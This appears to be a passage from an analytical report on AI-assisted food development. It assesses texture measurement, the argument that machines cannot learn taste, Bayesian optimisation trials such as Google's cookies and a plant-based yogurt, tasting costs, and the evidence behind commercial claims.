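Texture matters greatly in solid food, and NECTAR's tasters tended to prefer juicy, tender products. The standard laboratory test is Texture Profile Analysis, in which a machine compresses a piece of food twice and records the force. Each compression, or "bite", produces a peak on a graph. Hardness is the greatest force during the first bite. Cohesiveness is usually the area under the second peak divided by the area under the first, and springiness is the share of its height that the food recovers between bites. Multiplying them gives chewiness:

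$$\text{chewiness}=\text{hardness}\times\text{cohesiveness}\times\text{springiness}$$

Suppose a firm, crumbly patty has a hardness of 40 newtons, a cohesiveness of 0.3 and a springiness of 0.8. A softer, more rubbery patty has a hardness of 20 newtons, a cohesiveness of 0.6 and the same springiness. Chewiness is the product of these three values, so both patties score 9.6 newtons, though most people could tell them apart.

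*The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sharply criticises this test. Its author, who has worked on machine learning for food since 2022, compared a large amount of compression data with people's descriptions. Hardness tracked how tough a food is to bite, but the other measures didn't track anything an ordinary eater would recognise. The post also says that viscosity tracks the thickness of liquids and that the loudness of a crunch tracks the crispness of dry foods. It gives no figures, so these are one practitioner's observations, which others can't check.

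Even if the author is right, measures that don't track perception individually may be useful in combination. In the beer study, lactic acid had almost no overall correlation with appreciation, but it was the model's fourth most important input because sour beers form a separate group with its own fans. A model trained on the full force curves might find similar patterns in texture. It would need compression data and ratings for hundreds of foods of one type.

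### Testing the case against instruments

The forum post argues more broadly that machines will not learn to taste, and that people should therefore taste new foods on a huge scale. Its starting point is that food cannot be miniaturised. Biologists can run thousands of tiny experiments at once, but a millimetre of steak doesn't feel like a steak in the mouth. This is convincing for foods whose appeal depends on biting and chewing, but it applies much less to drinks, since a taster can judge a beer from a small glass.

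Chemical measurements of beer tracked bitterness and alcohol well, and tasters preferred the beers that the researchers altered using the model. These results contradict the post's further claim that no instrument usefully measures taste or texture, apart from a few exceptions such as the pH meter, which roughly tracks acidity. The claim may still be right for solid food, since TasteBench, the only test here that involved solid foods, didn't measure their chemistry or texture.

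The author argues that predicting the odour of single molecules will not transfer to food, because every ingredient changes the effect of the others. Fish sauce, for example, has a very different effect in a beer than in a Thai curry. Lee and colleagues note that their map gives no clear guidance on mixing, and TasteBench's encoder experiment also supports the argument, although its looked-up ingredients make it a poor test. These interactions are a reason to measure and model whole products, but they do not show that prediction is impossible.

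A stronger objection is that context and culture change flavour. According to the post, people enjoy a smell labelled as Parmesan and hate the same smell labelled as vomit, cheddar tastes more intense when dyed orange, and coffee tastes more bitter from a white mug. People also tend to like the food they grew up with. In the beer data, higher prices went with higher scores mainly among people who could know the price, which supports the objection.

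A label, a mug's colour, a price and a taster's country are all easy to record, although the author concludes that such influences are "not digitizable". A chemical analysis can't detect them because they are not in the food. A personalised reward model could use them as inputs along with the chemistry, if the data included them. Schreurs and colleagues had no information about their tasters' ages or cultures, and expect that adding it would improve the predictions.

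The post also says that a tasting machine would need a copy of every human receptor and a digital brain to interpret the signals. A machine might need both to experience flavour as people do, but the beer model had neither and still learned enough from measurements and reviews to help improve a beer.

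## Product development and commercial use with human tasters

The beer researchers used their model to alter a few beers and had people taste them, but did not repeat the process. A company developing a product can add the new ratings to its data, refit the model and use it to choose what to make next. Because people taste each batch before anyone designs the next one, they can catch the model's mistakes during the search.

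### Choosing what to taste next

When tests are expensive, developers often choose the next recipe by Bayesian optimisation. They first decide which ingredients to vary and by how much, make a few recipes spread across those ranges, and have people rate them. They then use a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to predict the ratings of untested recipes. The model is based on the assumption that similar recipes get similar ratings, so its predictions are most certain for recipes close to those people have tasted. Developers choose the next recipe with a formula that combines the predicted rating and its uncertainty. After people rate that recipe, the developers refit the model and repeat the process until the budget runs out.

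A common formula is the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best one so far, counting any failure as zero:

$$\text{EI}=(\mu-b)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-b}{\sigma}$$

Here $b$ is the best rating so far, $\mu$ is the predicted rating, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, and $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative and density functions of the normal distribution. Suppose the best cookie has a rating of 6.0. A close variant has a predicted rating of 6.1 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and an unusual recipe has a predicted rating of 5.8 with an uncertainty of 1.0. The expected improvement is 0.14 for the variant and 0.31 for the unusual recipe. The formula therefore picks the unusual one, which will probably be worse but has a greater chance of being much better.

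A fixed reward model lacks this correction. In the earlier example, the generator kept adding salt. People would have rated a soup with 12 grams of salt per litre about 5.9, compared with 6.9 for one with 8 grams, and a model refitted on those ratings would have favoured less salt.

An uncorrected error can be large. *Predicting food taste with bound-driven optimization* (2026) describes a program that adjusts a recipe's ingredients until a fixed model predicts the desired taste. One task was to make a pea soup less salty. The model predicted a saltiness of 30.5 for the soup, almost a third below the true value of 44, and a program that relies only on the model cannot detect that error.

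Some researchers have run the cycle without tasters. *Suggesting Cooking Recipes Through Simulation and Bayesian Optimization* (2018) replaces their ratings with simulated ones based on chefs' knowledge, for example that a very hot oven usually spoils a dish. This method can find the best recipe according to the chefs' beliefs, but it can't show that a belief is wrong. *Robotic Optimization of Powdered Beverages Leveraging Computer Vision and Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a collaboration between a laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL and Nestlé's researchers, uses a robot to prepare drinks and a camera to check them. The camera can assess the foam on a cappuccino but not its bitterness.

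### Google's cookies

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with real tasters at Google. It covers 144 chocolate chip cookie recipes, most of them suggested by Vizier, the company's optimisation software. The team baked 90 of them in Pittsburgh over eight days. Employees rated each cookie against a control cookie, and a typical tasting drew about 31 responses. The team first varied the salt, sugar, vanilla and chocolate chips, then added other ingredients, including orange extract and cayenne pepper. Whenever the conditions changed, they kept the old model and used the new ratings to correct it.

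They tested another 54 recipes at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where the cookies were one of the desserts at lunch. Each recipe got about 56 ratings on a seven-point scale, and the best averaged 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent". The chefs could edit a recipe before baking it, and the team entered the edited version in Vizier's data. The chefs made most of their edits early, before they came to trust the suggestions. Diners submitted only about 7 ratings per 100 cookies served, so people with strong opinions may have had too much influence.

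The paper's summary highlights "much less sugar in California". That is true of the recipes the final models predicted would be best, but not of the cookies that people rated highest. All amounts are for 167 grams of flour:

| Recipe | Sugar | Cayenne | Chocolate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, predicted best | 262 g | 1/4 tsp | 186 g, dark |
| Pittsburgh, highest rated | 108 g | 1/4 tsp | 196 g, dark |
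| California, predicted best | 90 g | almost none | 259 g, dark |
| California, highest rated | 127 g | 1/8 tsp | 245 g, milk |

The predicted best recipe for California has the least sugar the search allowed and almost the most chocolate, so a better recipe may lie outside the search range. Both Californian recipes have less cayenne than the Pittsburgh ones. But the team had halved the maximum amount of cayenne, and the Californian bakers chilled the dough overnight, so regional taste isn't the only possible explanation.

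The experiment also doesn't show how much the search improved the cookies. Kochanski and colleagues estimated that the best recipe in each stage was 0.9 to 2.9 standard deviations better than a random recipe from the same range, but they calculated this from Vizier's own model. Pittsburgh tasters regularly preferred the early cookies to the control, but those cookies were fresh, and the control was initially packaged Chips Ahoy.

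The cayenne divided the tasters. Kochanski and colleagues call optimising the average score a limitation of their design and suggest personalising cookies instead.

### The yogurt and cottage cheese trials

The Food Intelligence Lab, which belongs to the same non-profit as NECTAR, tested a similar method on plant-based dairy with the company Proxy Foods AI. According to IFT, they wanted a yogurt that matched a target for creaminess, tanginess, consistency and uniformity. An AI agent chose seven ingredients to vary, and Bayesian optimisation proposed three recipes. The team made them, had a panel rate them, and used the ratings to generate the next three. After ten rounds, 30 recipes and 40 hours, the best yogurt was within 1% of the target. A food scientist given the same amount of time came within 15%.

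Reports describe this result in different ways. *Expert-guided Bayesian optimization for sustainable protein formulation*, the paper on the method, gives utility scores of 0.992 for the algorithm and 0.850 for the food scientist, where 1 presumably means a perfect match. In *Open-source AI lab aims to close taste and texture gaps*, Anna Thomas, the lab's director of machine learning, told Food Ingredients First that the method did 17% better, which matches the ratio of those scores. In Protein Production Technology's *The intelligence layer* (2026), Proxy Foods' chief executive, Panos Kostopoulos, says the food scientist made about half as much progress as the algorithm. The algorithm improved the yogurt by 29% from its baseline, so the baseline's utility should have been about 0.77. If the food scientist started from the same baseline, the scores imply a little over a third of the algorithm's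 progress.

This was a single comparison with one food scientist. If the algorithm were no better than the average food scientist, it would win half of such contests. Sohum Patnaik of the lab told IFT's conference that the team wants more trials before generalising. Luck in the ratings could also have contributed to the result. If a panel tasted 30 identical yogurts and its scores had a random error of 3%, the top score would be about 6% too high on average. Having a new panel taste both final yogurts blind would reduce this problem.

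In the trial, a trained panel rated how closely the yogurt matched a target. The trial did not measure how much ordinary consumers liked it. According to Green Queen's *This Bezos-Funded Lab Wants to Use AI to Make Tastier Plant-Based Meat*, the yogurt matched dairy yogurt on every attribute except uniformity. It could still have an unpleasant aftertaste, which was not one of the four attributes.

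The team also used the method on a plant-based cottage cheese, and the panel's ratings rose by 26% in ten rounds. This makes it less likely that the yogurt result was due to chance. But the 26% is relative to the starting recipe, and a gain that size is easier to achieve if the starting recipe is poor.

The choice of ingredients matters as much as the search. The method's developers divide its shortfall into two parts. The selection gap is the difference between the best possible yogurt and the best one the chosen ingredients allow. The optimisation gap is how far the search falls short of the best yogurt those ingredients allow. Varying more ingredients can reduce the selection gap but tends to increase the optimisation gap, because the same 30 recipes have to cover more possibilities. The developers warn that a language model that chooses the wrong ingredients can make the search worse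 than picking recipes at random. On 24 simulated formulation tasks, the version guided by a language model beat every other method they tried, but simulations can't show how often the model would choose badly with real food.

### What screening could save

A model can also save money before the first tasting by ruling out weak candidates. Suppose a company has nine prototypes, about the average number of products in a TasteBench category, and a tasting covers three of them. Testing all nine takes three tastings, and testing only the model's top three takes one. The prices below are those that Thomas and colleagues cite for a small university panel and for the cheapest and dearest outsourced consumer tests:

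| Price of one tasting | Cost of testing all nine | Saving from screening | Screening pays if missing the best prototype costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,100 | $6,300 | $4,200 | $12,600 |
| $18,000 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $108,000 |
| $85,000 | $255,000 | $170,000 | $510,000 |

The last column uses TasteBench's best screening result, in which the model's top three included the winner in two-thirds of categories. The company would therefore lose its best prototype one time in three, so screening pays only if it saves more than a third of what losing that prototype would cost. This assumes that testing all nine would always identify the best one. A large company that expects a better product to earn it millions should test all nine, even at the highest price.

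The case for screening is much stronger if the company can afford only one tasting. Three of the nine prototypes picked at random would include the best one a third of the time, while three picked by the model would include it two thirds of the time. But the model might do worse on one company's prototypes than on rival brands. The company would also still have to make all nine, because the model relied on photographs. Thomas and colleagues warn that relying on screening too early could eliminate promising products and narrow the range of designs that companies try.

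At these prices, separate tastings for all ten rounds of the yogurt trial would have cost a total of $21,000 with university panels and $180,000 to $850,000 with outsourced consumer tests. A small company would probably need its own panel to run such a search.

### Commercial claims

Published trials cover only a small part of what companies say AI can do for product development. Kostopoulos wants Proxy Foods to do about 90% of the work on computers and to use the laboratory mainly for validation. He says a 90% reduction in laboratory time is "demonstrable", but the interview includes no measurements to support this. The yogurt trial at least compared the product with dairy yogurt and with a food scientist's work, but its figures come from the people who developed the method, one of whom sells it.

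Junaid Mehmood, a process technologist at Danone, describes a search of this kind in *Optimizing Recipe Formulation Using Machine Learning, Sequential Learning, and Design of Experiment*. He says it found the optimal mixture in fewer than 100 laboratory experiments. That figure measures the search's efficiency, but judging the product would require a blind tasting against what Danone already sells.

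The most detailed tasting of AI-designed food comes from a university. In *Generative AI enables human-centered design of sustainable plant-based foods*, Tac and Kuhl (2026) trained a generator on existing burger recipes and used it to design six plant-based burgers. An executive chef kept the ingredients but adjusted the amounts. In a San Francisco restaurant, 101 meat eaters tasted all six without knowing what was in them. The mushroom burger averaged 5.3 out of 7 for overall liking, the same as a Big Mac. The next best, made with chickpeas, averaged 4.6, and a savoury oat burger averaged 3.1.

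The tasting was blind, but the Big Mac's score came from an earlier survey at the same restaurant. People may have rated the mushroom burger more generously because they were comparing it with five worse ones. Tac and Kuhl acknowledge that serving both burgers to the same people would be a stronger test. They also note that the results depend on the chef as well as the generator. To separate their effects, the chef would have to design some burgers without the generator, and the same people would have to taste those too.

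Tac and Kuhl used the tasters' ratings to work out what people liked, though the burger generator did not learn from them. People who reported a good aftertaste rated the flavour 1.12 points higher, other things being equal, and those who found the texture tough rated it 1.33 points lower. When the researchers applied these relationships to an earlier survey, their predictions of average liking were off by 0.13 to 0.52 points. But the model's inputs are what people report after eating, so it can't score a burger nobody has tasted. A developer could still use it to see that a bad aftertaste is worth fixing.

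Independent tests are usually informal. A Daily Meal writer baked several batches of Google's cross between bread and a cookie for *We Tried Google's AI-Developed Cookie Bread Recipe* and found an ordinary chocolate chip cookie better and easier to make. The writer's children asked for more. The writer had no commercial interest in the recipe but knew its origin, and one household's opinion is weak evidence.

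### Mass tasting or fewer tastings

The Effective Altruism Forum post *The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste* proposes having automated factories make thousands of new foods a day and tens of thousands of people taste them. Caroline Cotto, NECTAR's managing director, told The Spoon that at least 100 people try each product and that each taster eats about six in a sitting. At those rates, a factory making 2,000 products a day would need about 33,000 tasters a day.

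The post argues that successful foods already come from making things and seeing whether people like them, while sensory science mostly helps companies keep existing products the same. The author writes that if predicting flavour worked, we would have seen results by now, but vegan cheese is still terrible. This is some evidence against the prediction methods companies have used so far, but it is also evidence against ordinary tasting, since companies have been tasting vegan cheese for years. The author proposes far more tasting but doesn't report any trial at that scale.

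Even with mass tasting, developers would need a way to choose which recipes to make. Seven ingredients at five levels each give 78,125 recipes, which the imagined factory could test in 39 days. With 14 ingredients there are about 6 billion, which would take more than 8,000 years. The yogurt search came close to its target with 30 recipes because each round of ratings guided the choice of recipes for the next.

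Supporters of prediction disagree about whether it can replace human tasters. Cotto told The Spoon that the lab's planned model should "kind of bypass the need" for expensive consumer panels. Thomas expects panels to remain critical and models to reduce the number of evaluations people have to make. The evidence so far fits Thomas's view better. People rated every recipe in the yogurt trial, and TasteBench's models did about as well as one untrained taster, which may be good enough to discard weak candidates but not to approve a product for sale.

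A developer can also combine predictions with tastings. *LABO* (2026) treats the real result $f(x)$ of an experiment as a language model's prediction $m(x)$, multiplied by a learned factor $\rho$, plus a correction $\delta(x)$ learned from experiments:

$$f(x)=\rho\,m(x)+\delta(x)$$

If the predictions are useless, $\rho$ can shrink towards zero, and the search then relies on the experiments. On a range of scientific problems, this method found better candidates than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the predictions were helpful, and did about as well when they weren't. In a tasting, $m(x)$ could be a reward model's score and the experiments could be meals. The score would reduce the number of tastings needed where it was accurate, and the tasters' ratings would correct its errors.

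The lab has a $2 million grant from the Bezos Earth Fund to build an open-source tool over two years. It plans to combine NECTAR's ratings with measurements of texture, acidity and chemical composition. Cotto said the team is also studying households' grocery purchases to learn which sensory qualities predict sales. Repeat purchases would be useful preference data because the buyers have usually eaten the product, but price, advertising and shelf position also affect what they buy.

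Tasting data is even scarcer for meat grown from animal cells, the forum post's main concern. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) found no one using AI to improve the meat's taste or texture, though they note that their search was not exhaustive and that companies may keep such work secret. They think AI could help within five years and recommend building public datasets that record the composition of each sample and how people perceive it.
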